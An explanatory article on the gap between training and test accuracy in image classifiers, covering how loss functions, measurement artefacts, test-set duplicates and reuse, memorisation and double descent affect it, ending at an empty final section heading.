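# The gap between training and test accuracy: what it says about overfitting, and how the loss function changes it

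## Training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap between them

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts the rule to fit a set of examples with correct labels. The resulting classifier usually gets more of those examples right than it gets of new ones, and researchers call the difference the generalisation gap. Most people who train classifiers read a large gap as a warning of overfitting, which means that the classifier has learned chance features of its examples instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. The gap can also vary with the loss function, the measure of error that the algorithm is designed to reduce during training.

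### Networks and image sets

Much of the evidence on the subject comes from convolutional networks. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and training adjusts the weights. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image, so the same weights respond to a local pattern wherever it occurs. Such a layer has far fewer weights to learn than one that connects every input to every output. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colour gradients, and deeper ones to textures and parts of objects, as Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) explain in *Mathematics of Data Science*, a graduate textbook.

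This research often uses two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains grey-level images of handwritten digits in ten classes, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

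The algorithm fits the training set, and developers keep the rest as held-out data. They use one part of it, the validation set, to make choices such as how many layers to build or when to stop training, and another part, the test set, for the final measurement. Bandeira and colleagues give 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test as a common split, and say that the test set should be used exactly once. MNIST and CIFAR-10 come with only a training set and a test set, so anyone who wants a validation set has to take it from the training images.

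Comparing training and test scores makes sense only if the two sets contain the same kind of data. MNIST was created partly because an earlier collection did not meet this condition. The American standards agency NIST had designated digits written by Census Bureau employees for training and digits written by high-school students for testing. The employees' digits were much cleaner, so a classifier trained on them and tested on the students' would have lost accuracy both because the test images were new and because they were harder. LeCun and colleagues therefore put equal numbers of digits from the two sources into each set and made sure that no writer contributed to both sets.

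### The errors and the gaps in symbols

Learning theory usually assumes that all examples, in training and afterwards, come independently from one unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of an input $X$ and a label $Y$. The expected error of a classifier $h$ is then the probability that it mislabels a randomly picked example:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) = \Pr\big(h(X) \neq Y\big), \quad \text{with } (X,Y) \text{ drawn from } \mathcal{D}.$$

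Nobody can compute this number, since nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$. What anyone can compute is the fraction of mistakes on a particular set of examples. For a training set $S$ of $n$ examples and a test set $T$ of $m$ examples, the training error and the test error are

$$L_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y], \qquad L_T(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y],$$

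where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is one minus error.

These quantities give rise to more than one gap:

- The **population gap** is $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h)$, the expected error minus the training error.
- The **accuracy gap** is training accuracy minus test accuracy, which equals $L_T(h) - L_S(h)$. The usual unit is the percentage point: 98% in training and 91% on the test set make a gap of 7 points.
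- The **loss gap** is the average loss on the test set minus the average loss on the training set, with the same loss function on both sides.

All three are positive when the classifier does better on its training data. Some theorists drop the sign. For example, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the gap as the absolute difference between expected error and training error. In practice, the sign is worth keeping because it shows which set the classifier did better on.

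Theorems are about the population gap, although people report the accuracy gap. Bandeira and colleagues argue that test error only estimates expected error, and that conflating the two can hide the effects of test-set noise, data reuse and distribution shift. Noise arises because the 10,000 test images are a finite sample. Data reuse means consulting the test set repeatedly while choosing between networks, after which the best network's score is no longer a measurement on fresh data. Distribution shift means that the test images come from a different population, as the students' digits did.

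Test error is a far better estimate of error on new data than training error is. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the classifier does not depend on the test examples, so measuring its error on them is like polling a random sample. Its error on the training examples is in general a biased estimate, because those examples were used to build it. An extreme case is nearest-neighbour classification, which stores the whole training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. Each training example is its own closest match, so the training error is zero even if the method has no predictive value.

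### Why the smallest gap can belong to the worst network

Rearranging the definition of the accuracy gap gives an identity that holds for every classifier:

$$\text{test error} = \text{training error} + \text{gap}.$$

Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) writes population error as training error plus the gap, and draws the usual conclusion that once optimisation has made the training error small, only the gap remains to worry about. This conclusion depends heavily on the training error being small, as three hypothetical networks, all trained and tested on CIFAR-10, illustrate.

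| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training error | Gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every training label | 100% | 93% | 0% | 7 points | 7% |
| Fits most training labels | 72% | 71% | 28% | 1 point | 29% |
| Always answers "cat" | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0 points | 90% |

The always-"cat" network is useless as a classifier but has no gap. It scores exactly 10% on both sets, because CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images of each class. The network with the largest gap makes about a quarter as many test mistakes as the one with a gap of one point. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the similar example of an untrained network, which has a small gap but can have a very large test error.

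A smaller gap does mean a better network when the networks being compared have the same training accuracy. If two networks fit every training label and have gaps of 7 and 5 points, the second has the higher test accuracy by 2 points. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) treats a lower gap as a sign of better performance, on the assumption that training accuracies are generally high. That is often realistic for large networks on clean data, but it is less safe when someone has changed the training procedure, since the change may have lowered training accuracy. Suppose a new loss function cuts the first network's gap from 7 points to 4. Its test accuracy may have risen from 93% to 96%, or its training accuracy may have dropped to 96% and its test accuracy to 92%, which would make it a worse network despite the smaller gap.

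### Overfitting and underfitting

Textbooks often define overfitting as a large difference between a model's fit on training data and its fit on test data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* defines it this way, and *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) uses the word in the same sense. By this definition, the 93% network overfits. But most people who ask whether a network overfits want to know whether fitting the training data so closely has made it worse on new data, and calling the gap overfitting doesn't answer that question.

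Overfitting is better defined separately from the gap, as fitting the training data in a way that makes performance on unseen data worse than it could have been. Bandeira and colleagues describe the typical cause, a model flexible enough to fit the noise in a finite sample. A gap can be a sign of overfitting, but confirming it requires comparing the network with other versions of it. If the 93% network had reached 95% on held-out images halfway through training, the second half of training lowered its accuracy, and the network overfits. If no earlier stopping point or other setting beats 93%, the 7-point gap is weak evidence of overfitting, because networks can fit every training label (called interpolation) and still classify new images well.

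Underfitting is the failure to learn patterns that the data would support, which leaves both training and test performance poor. The model may be too simple for the task, training may have stopped too early, or a penalty may have kept the weights too small. The 71% network underfits, because another network reached 93% using the same images. The gap of 1 point does not show this, because on a task with labels so ambiguous that no classifier could exceed 72%, the same two scores would be close to the best possible.

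### From scores to losses

The last layer of a classification network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each of the $K$ classes. The network predicts the class with the largest of these logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The margin is the logit of the correct class $y$ minus the largest logit among the other classes, $z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k$. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

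To turn logits into probabilities, networks use the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(z,y) = -\log p_y.$$

It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A single mistake therefore adds at most $1/n$ to the error on $n$ examples, but it can add any amount to their average cross-entropy. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) calls cross-entropy more or less the de facto standard for training neural networks. The older square loss compares the outputs with a target vector that has 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere:

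$$\ell_{\text{sq}}(z,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(z_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)^2.$$

Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. Softmax gives cat a probability of about 0.67, so the cross-entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.41. The square loss, with targets of 1 for cat and 0 for the other classes, is $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$. Doubling all the logits doesn't change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. Cross-entropy falls to 0.14 because the probability of cat rises to about 0.87, but the square loss rises to 13 because the cat and dog scores are now further from their targets. The two losses therefore push the logits in different directions during training, even though the network already classifies the picture correctly.

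Training on accuracy itself would avoid such disagreements, but gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot do it. Gradient descent computes how the average loss would change with a tiny change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes the class predicted for an image, so the number of mistakes usually stays the same. The derivative of the error count is therefore zero wherever it exists, as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) notes, and gives no direction in which to change the weights. Cross-entropy changes smoothly as a prediction improves. *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) shows that its derivative with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the target vector. For the cat picture with its original logits, that is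 roughly −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so a step that lowers the loss raises the cat's logit and lowers the other two.

A loss used in place of the error count in this way is called a surrogate. Suppose there are two classes and the loss is a convex function of the score multiplied by a label of +1 or −1. Then, by a known theorem, minimising the expected loss also minimises the expected error if and only if the loss is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. The theorem concerns minimisation over the whole distribution and every possible classifier, so it does not extend to the gap that one network shows after training on 50,000 images.

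The training objective, which the algorithm minimises, often adds a penalty to the loss, for instance on large weights. The loss gap should exclude this penalty, which would otherwise count only towards the training loss.

Accuracy remains the usual metric because it measures what users of a classifier mostly care about, and because it puts networks trained on different losses on one scale, which loss values don't. For example, a ten-class network that fits the square loss perfectly outputs a logit of 1 for the right class and 0 for the other nine on every image. Its accuracy is 100% and its square loss is zero, but softmax turns those logits into a probability of only 0.23 for the right class, so its cross-entropy is 1.46.

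## Measuring the gap accurately

Training software prints a training accuracy and a held-out accuracy after every pass through the data, and many people subtract one from the other to get the accuracy gap. The result can be off by several percentage points, and can even have the wrong sign, because the two accuracies are measured under different conditions.

### Training accuracy after the epoch

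An epoch is one pass through the training set, during which the algorithm adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. According to the documentation of Keras, a widely used deep-learning library, the displayed training loss is an average over the batches of the current epoch, while the network is still changing. The test loss is computed with the network as it stands at the end of the epoch. The logged training accuracy is also an average over the epoch. If accuracy on the training images climbs steadily from 80% to 84% during an epoch, the log shows about 82%, and the measured gap is 2 points too small. The training figure lags by about half an epoch, which matters most early in training, when accuracy is still improving a lot with each epoch.

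A real example comes from a PyImageSearch computer vision tutorial that trains a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The log for the first epoch shows 81.8% accuracy on the training images and 88.2% on the held-out ones, an apparent gap of −6.3 points. After 25 epochs, the figures are 93.7% and 93.1%, an apparent gap of +0.6 points.

Many networks also work differently during training than during testing, which, like the lag, makes the gap harder to measure accurately. Dropout, a common technique against overfitting, sets a random share of a layer's inputs to zero at each training step. According to Keras' *Dropout layer* documentation, the layer scales up the remaining inputs to compensate, and drops nothing after training. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the network therefore classifies each training image with about half of that layer's inputs missing,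 but classifies test images with all of them present. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, uses the mean and variance of the current batch during training and running estimates of them afterwards.

Libraries have a switch, usually called evaluation mode, that turns off these training-time behaviours. The forum thread *'model.eval()' vs 'with torch.no_grad()'* explains that PyTorch has a separate switch for turning off gradient calculations. Someone who uses only that second switch will still measure accuracy with dropout on.

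Data augmentation has a similar effect. Developers often crop, flip or shift the training images at random, but leave the test images unaltered. The network therefore trains on a slightly different version of each image in every epoch. Some of these versions are harder to recognise than the original, for example when a crop cuts off most of a cat.

The following invented log shows how large these effects can be in a network trained with dropout and augmentation. The recomputed figures come from running the unaltered training images through the network in evaluation mode after the epoch.

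| Epoch | Training accuracy in the log | Recomputed training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap from the log | Recomputed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 58% | 57% | −13 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 76% | 87% | 82% | −6 points | 5 points |
| 50 | 88% | 98% | 88% | 0 points | 10 points |

At epoch 50 the logged gap is zero, although the network classifies 98% of its training images correctly and only 88% of the test images. Nearly all of this 10-point difference is hidden by dropout and augmentation, since accuracy barely changes within an epoch by then and the half-epoch lag hardly contributes. The logged gap is therefore particularly misleading for judging such techniques. Stronger augmentation directly lowers the logged training accuracy, so it can seem to reduce overfitting even if the recomputed gap stays the same.

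Recomputing takes one extra pass through the training set, without weight updates. It also corrects the loss gap, as long as the calculation leaves out any penalty on the weights. A slightly negative gap may be due to chance, but if the gap is still clearly negative after recomputing, it is worth checking PyImageSearch's other possible explanations, that the held-out images are easier than the training images or that some training images leaked into the held-out set.

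### Sampling error

A different set of 10,000 test images from the same distribution would give a slightly different test accuracy. To see how different, let $p$ be the network's expected accuracy, and score each of $m$ test images 1 if the network gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. Each score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. If the images are independent, the total of the scores has variance $mp(1-p)$. Accuracy is that total divided by $m$, so its variance is $p(1-p)/m$, and its standard error is the square root:

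$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

At 80% accuracy, the standard error of test accuracy is 0.4 points with 10,000 test images and 1.3 points with 1,000. Test accuracy falls within about two standard errors of expected accuracy 95% of the time, so the margins are roughly 0.8 and 2.5 points. The margins narrow as accuracy approaches 100%. With 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.26 points for a network at 93% accuracy and 0.1 points for one at 99%.

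The gap has the same standard error as test accuracy, because training accuracy is known exactly for a given training set. A network with 100% training accuracy and 93% test accuracy on 10,000 images therefore has a population gap of 7 points, give or take half a point.

Comparing two networks adds a second source of error. Suppose both networks classify about 80% of test images correctly, and their gaps are 8 and 7 points. If each network had its own 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2} \times 0.4$, or 0.57 points, and a difference of 1 point could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 images each, the standard error would be 1.8 points, and even a difference of 3 points would be doubtful.

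Researchers usually test both networks on the same images, which allows a tighter comparison. Two networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, and those shared failures cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. Let $b$ be the fraction of test images that only the first network gets right, and $c$ the fraction that only the second gets right. The difference in test accuracy is $b - c$, and its standard error is

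$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{m}}.$$

If $b$ is 3.5% and $c$ is 2.5%, the networks differ by 1 point, with a standard error of only 0.24 points on 10,000 images. The difference is now about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The calculation requires a record of which images each network got right, not just the two overall accuracies.

Even a paired comparison of two trained networks can't establish that one loss function leads to smaller gaps than another, because training is partly random. The random seed determines the initial weights, the order of the images and the random crops, so a different seed produces a different network. Suppose five runs with one loss give gaps of 6.6, 7.1, 7.4, 6.9 and 7.0 points, and five runs with another give 6.3, 6.9, 7.2, 6.5 and 6.6. The averages are 7.0 and 6.7. The standard error of their difference,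 estimated from the spread of the runs, is about 0.2 points, so the evidence that the second loss gives smaller gaps is weak. With only one run of each, the second loss could have looked anywhere from 1.1 points better to 0.6 points worse, depending on the seeds.

Averaging over more seeds reduces the error from variation between runs but not the sampling error of the test set, since every run uses the same test images. A fair comparison of loss functions also depends on how carefully the researchers tuned each one.

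### Images in both the training set and the test set

The standard error assumes that the test images are new to the network, but some of CIFAR's test images duplicate training images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for these duplicates in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. Comparing pixels would have missed shifted, stretched or recoloured copies, so they trained a small convolutional network on the training images and used its internal features to find the training image most similar to each test image. An annotator then checked the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row that were clearly different. Most of the duplicates were differently processed versions of the same photograph.

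Barz and Denzler found that 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 had a duplicate in the training set, and another 39 had one within the test set. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 891 and 104. Their reported rates of 3.3% and 10% combine the two kinds, so 2.9% of CIFAR-10 test images and 8.9% of CIFAR-100 test images have a duplicate in the training set. The count depends on how similar two images must be to be considered duplicates. Barz and Denzler note that an earlier study had put the overlap for CIFAR-10 at 8%.

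Networks classify test images much more accurately when the training set contains duplicates of them. On CIFAR-10, the 110-layer ResNet-110 misclassified none of the duplicated test images, compared with 5.3% of the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, it misclassified 2.9% of the duplicated images, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set.

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the collection that CIFAR came from, and called the result ciFAIR. Across six architectures, test error rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The training images stayed the same, so the accuracy gap grew by the same amounts. The ranking of the architectures hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 only two swapped places, and their error rates had differed by 0.01 points, or one test image.

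The rise on CIFAR-10 probably overstates the effect of the duplicates. ResNet-110's error went from 5.26% to 5.77%, or 51 more mistakes, all of which must be on the 325 or so replacement images. Its error rate on the replacements is therefore about 16%, three times the rate on the original test images without duplicates. The replacements seem harder than typical CIFAR-10 images, perhaps because Barz and Denzler accepted only images that did not closely resemble existing ones. Deleting the 286 duplicates without replacing them would have raised the error to about 5.4%, an increase of 0.15 points. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives an increase of 2.3 points, so most of the rise there comes from the duplicates.

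Fashion-MNIST has the same problem. *Training on test data* (2019) describes a similar search that removed 5.98% of its test images, and the accuracy of four simple classifiers then fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Unlike sampling error, this bias always makes the gap look smaller, and more seeds or a larger test set with the same share of duplicates would not remove it.

### Repeated use of one test set

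Choosing networks by their test scores can also make a test set less reliable, even if it shares no images with the training set. Suppose a researcher trains 20 networks, all with an expected accuracy of exactly 80%, and reports the one with the best test score. With 10,000 test images and independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 80.7% on average by luck, so its gap would look about 0.7 points too small. Real networks share many of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but researchers have used the CIFAR-10 test set far more than 20 times.

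*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) measured the effect in 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants compete to make the best predictions on a dataset. Kaggle gives participants the test examples without labels and secretly divides them into a public and a private part. Participants can submit predictions many times and see their public score each time, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the competition ends. If participants had fitted their models to the public part, public scores would be systematically higher than private ones.

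In 34 competitions scored by accuracy, scores on the public and private parts of the test data were usually close, even where participants had made up to 35,000 submissions. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting to the public part should be worst, two of the four largest competitions showed deviations of about 1 point, and in one of those two the private scores were higher. Five competitions had much larger differences, but all five had unusual test data. In one, the two parts did not come from the same distribution, and in another the public part had only 90 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting to the test data.

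They also checked whether the remaining differences could be due to chance. For each submission, they kept its total number of mistakes fixed and calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Large differences were more common than this calculation predicts, especially among the top submissions. Some overfitting to the public part may therefore have occurred, though the calculation treats submissions as independent when many probably used similar models. With hundreds of thousands of test examples, the calculation also detects differences too small to matter.

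These results suggest that test-set reuse is unlikely to shrink the measured gap by several points. They are weaker evidence about half-point differences between losses, which are within the range of the deviations on Kaggle. CIFAR-10 is also more vulnerable to overfitting through reuse than a Kaggle competition, because its test labels are public. Newly collected test sets such as CIFAR-10.1 provide a more direct check.

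### The epoch at which to read the gap

The gap usually grows during training, so its size depends on when it is measured. In the invented log above, the same network has a recomputed gap of 1 point after the first epoch and 10 points after the fiftieth. Comparing two networks at the same epoch does not remove this problem if one learns faster. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer network on Fashion-MNIST with two versions of gradient descent. It reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 epochs with one version and about 114 with the other. A comparison at epoch 50 would have matched a network that fitted every training label with one that did not yet. A new loss function can also change how fast a network learns.

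One solution is to compare networks at the same training accuracy. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) describes a 2020 contest on predicting the gap that did something close to this. The organisers trained all the networks to nearly the same, very low training loss, so ranking them by gap or by test accuracy gave essentially the same order. Another is to use the epoch with the best validation accuracy, which is closer to how developers choose a network in practice. Either way, researchers should fix the rule in advance, because picking the epoch with the best test accuracy out of 50 amounts to using the test set 50 times.

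### Predicting the gap from training data alone

A reliable way to predict the gap without held-out data would avoid several of these problems. It would also let developers train on all of their labelled images, as *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) points out. Mathematical upper bounds on the gap tend to overestimate it greatly, according to *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks* (Jiang, 2019), so researchers have looked for measurements that track the gap in practice.

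An influential early attempt used margins. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, measured them as distances instead of differences between logits. Their margin is the distance that an image, or its representation in a hidden layer, would have to move before another class tied with the correct one. An exact calculation is not feasible for deep networks, so they used the approximation

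$$d \approx \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert \nabla z_y - \nabla z_k \rVert_2},$$

where $k$ is the highest-scoring wrong class and the gradients show how the two logits change as the representation moves. They divided each distance by the overall spread of the layer's values, because rescaling the weights of neighbouring layers can change the raw distances without changing any prediction. Five statistics of the resulting distribution, such as the median and quartiles, at each of four layers gave 20 numbers per network. A linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers then predicted the accuracy gap.

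The regression predicted the gap well. For 216 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with gaps from 1 to 35 points, it explained 90% of the variation in the gap among networks left out of the fit. The figure was 81% for a set of deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and 96% for similar ones on CIFAR-100. The method needs no held-out images for the network in question, but Jiang and colleagues needed test data to measure the gaps of the networks they used to fit the regression. A regression fitted to networks trained with one loss also may not work for networks trained with another.

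Later work showed that how well margins predict the gap depends heavily on how they are measured. On the 550 networks from the 2020 contest, Mouton and colleagues found that margins measured at the input failed to predict the gap in most of the tasks. Their explanation is that the smallest change that moves an image into another class often alters it in ways that real images never vary, such as by changing the border pixels of an MNIST digit, which are black in every training image. Predictions improved when they measured distance only along the few directions in which the training images vary most.

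More generally, Zhang and Louis found that small changes to the training procedure can drastically alter measures computed from trained networks while test error stays almost the same. One such measure, the path norm, combines the sizes of the weights along every route from input to output. In their 50-layer network, switching the version of gradient descent lowered it from around 100,000 to around 0.1 on small training sets. The path norm also kept changing after the network had reached 100% training accuracy. Changing the loss function could easily change such a sensitive measure even if the gap stayed the same.

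Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, proposed an estimator with a firmer theoretical basis. It uses the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. From this matrix they compute a "soft rank",

$$\operatorname{rank}_\lambda(F) = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{s_i + \lambda},$$

where the $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in one direction. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an eigenvalue of 1 adds 0.99 to the sum and an eigenvalue of 0.0001 adds only 0.01, so the soft rank roughly counts the directions in which the data, and not the penalty, determined the weights.

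Shoham and colleagues prove that when the number $n$ of training examples is large and weight decay is weak, the expected loss gap is close to the soft rank divided by $n$. The result requires some technical conditions and a calibrated network, meaning one whose probabilities match the actual frequencies. In their tests on small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, the soft rank had a Kendall correlation of 0.84 with the gap, so it put about 92% of pairs of networks in the right order. The largest eigenvalue alone, an older measure, had a correlation of 0.08. These results are for the loss gap, which can change while the accuracy gap stays the same.

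The estimator also becomes less reliable as overfitting increases. For uncalibrated networks, the theory multiplies the soft rank by a second factor, the ratio of the network's squared error to its uncertainty. An overfitted network is confident and right on nearly all its training images, so the ratio computed from them is close to zero. On new images the same network is sometimes confident and wrong, which can make the ratio very large. Training data alone cannot show how often that happens, so measuring the network's gap still requires held-out images.

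## When a gap indicates overfitting and when it does not

The usual advice for a network with 100% training accuracy and 86% test accuracy is to make it fit its training images less closely. The reasoning behind this advice has three steps:

1. The gap is large.
2. The network has therefore learned peculiarities of its training images that do not carry over to new ones.
3. It would therefore do better on new images if it fitted the training images less closely.

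If the gap remains after careful measurement, the network has memorised something. But memorising often does little harm, and trying to prevent it can produce a smaller gap and a worse network.

### What a large gap shows about memorisation

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how much a network can memorise. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a label picked at random from the ten classes, then trained several standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The random labels have no relationship to the images, so the expected test accuracy is 10% for any network.

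| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three fully connected layers | True | 100% | 52.4% |
| Three fully connected layers | Random | 100% | 10.5% |

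The small Inception network has 1.65 million weights, or 33 for each training image, and it fitted every random label. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a full-size Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

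These results undermined a common explanation of why networks do well on new images. Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap if the set of classifiers that training can produce is not too flexible. The theory gives no useful guarantee for a set flexible enough to fit random labels, yet the same Inception network classifies 86% of new images correctly after training on the true labels.

With random labels, the 90-point gap is entirely due to memorisation. The 14-point gap with true labels also shows some memorisation. If we remove one training image and retrain the network, it will classify that image correctly with a probability of about 86%, as it would any test image. When the image is in the training set, the network always gets it right. So on average, the network gets about 14% of its training images right only because it trained on them. Some of these images may have wrong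 labels, and others may just be unusual, such as a cat photographed from above.

### Why memorising need not do harm

Suppose that 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong at random, in both the training set and the test set. The best possible rule always gives the true class, so it scores 90% on both sets and has no gap. Now suppose a program uses this rule, but first checks a lookup table of the training images and their given labels. Training accuracy rises to 100%, while test accuracy stays at 90% because the test images are not in the table. The program has memorised every wrong label in the training set and has a gap of 10 points, but no classifier can do better on new images.

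Sterkenburg and colleagues give the general result. If the best possible classifier has an expected error of $q$ because the labels are noisy, then every classifier that fits all its training labels has a population gap of at least $q$:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h) = L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - 0 \geq q.$$

More training data does not lower this minimum. With 10% wrong labels, an interpolating classifier has a gap of at least 10 points.

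Memorising does harm if the memorised labels also affect predictions for other images, as they do in nearest-neighbour classification. Suppose there are two classes, again with 10% wrong labels, and so much training data that the closest stored image nearly always has the same true class as the new one. The prediction disagrees with the new image's label whenever exactly one of the two images is mislabelled, which happens with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 18%. Of the 18-point gap, 10 points are unavoidable, and the other 8 come from wrong labels that the method copies onto new images. A vote among many neighbours would fit the training labels less closely and remove most of those 8 points. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) uses nearest-neighbour classification as the standard example of "tempered" overfitting, in which the error approaches roughly twice the lowest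 possible rate.

Wrong labels can also lower a neural network's test accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of CIFAR-10's labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, but test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. It may have fallen both because the networks memorised wrong labels and because they had fewer correct labels to learn from.

With the original labels, however, fitting every training image seems to have done little harm to test accuracy. The Inception network reached 100% training accuracy in all four versions that Zhang and colleagues tried. Its test accuracy was 85.8% without any technique against overfitting, 86.0% with weight decay, 89.3% with random crops of the training images and 89.1% with both. Random crops therefore raised test accuracy and shrank the gap by 3.5 points, although the network still fitted every label. Stopping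 training early, a more direct way to fit less, could have helped in some runs without other techniques, but Zhang and colleagues found that it was not necessarily helpful on CIFAR-10.

Researchers first called this phenomenon "benign overfitting". Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation", following Alicia Curth's objection that "overfitting" already implies poor performance on new data. They add that interpolation still leads to poor performance in many settings, so 100% training accuracy is not in itself a good sign either.

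### Double descent

The belief that closer fitting worsens predictions has a basis in classical statistics. As a model gets more adjustable parameters, its test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling at first because the model can express more real patterns, then rising because it starts to fit noise. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that for several kinds of model, including neural networks, test error peaks at about the size where the model can only just fit all its training data, then falls again in larger models, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent.

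*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) attributes the second descent to the number of ways a model can fit its training set exactly. At the peak in test error, the model is barely able to fit the training set, and there is almost no choice of exact fit. The fit has to pass through every noisy label, even if this makes the predictions swing wildly between them. A larger model has many exact fits, and training can find a smooth one. For linear models, gradient descent starting from zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest weights.

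Nothing about this is special to neural networks, as Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues with an example from curve fitting. He fits points with a polynomial of degree 150, using a penalty that is larger for higher powers:

$$\text{objective} = -\log p(\text{data} \mid w) + \sum_{j} \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. If the points lie on a straight line, the polynomial becomes a straight line, since higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the points are pure noise, the same polynomial can fit them perfectly. The ability to fit noise therefore does little harm to a model that prefers simple fits when they are available.

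*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) reproduced double descent by gradually widening a small network trained on data with 15% label noise. Test error peaked at 1,210 parameters, close to the number of training examples, 1,257. A network at such a peak overfits, because a smaller one would do better on new data. But a larger one could also do better, despite its greater capacity to memorise. Networks large enough to fit every label have zero training error, so the gap equals the test error and shrinks as the networks grow in the second descent.

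*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that the peak does not appear in all networks and that wrong labels make it stronger. Demonstrations often use unusual conditions. For example, *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) shows the peak in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels for up to 4,000 epochs. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent is no longer expected with early stopping, and it is generally absent from studies of how language models and image models improve with size. Double descent is therefore relevant to everyday training mainly because it refutes the general rule that a model able to fit its training data exactly must be too large.

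### Training on images that never repeat

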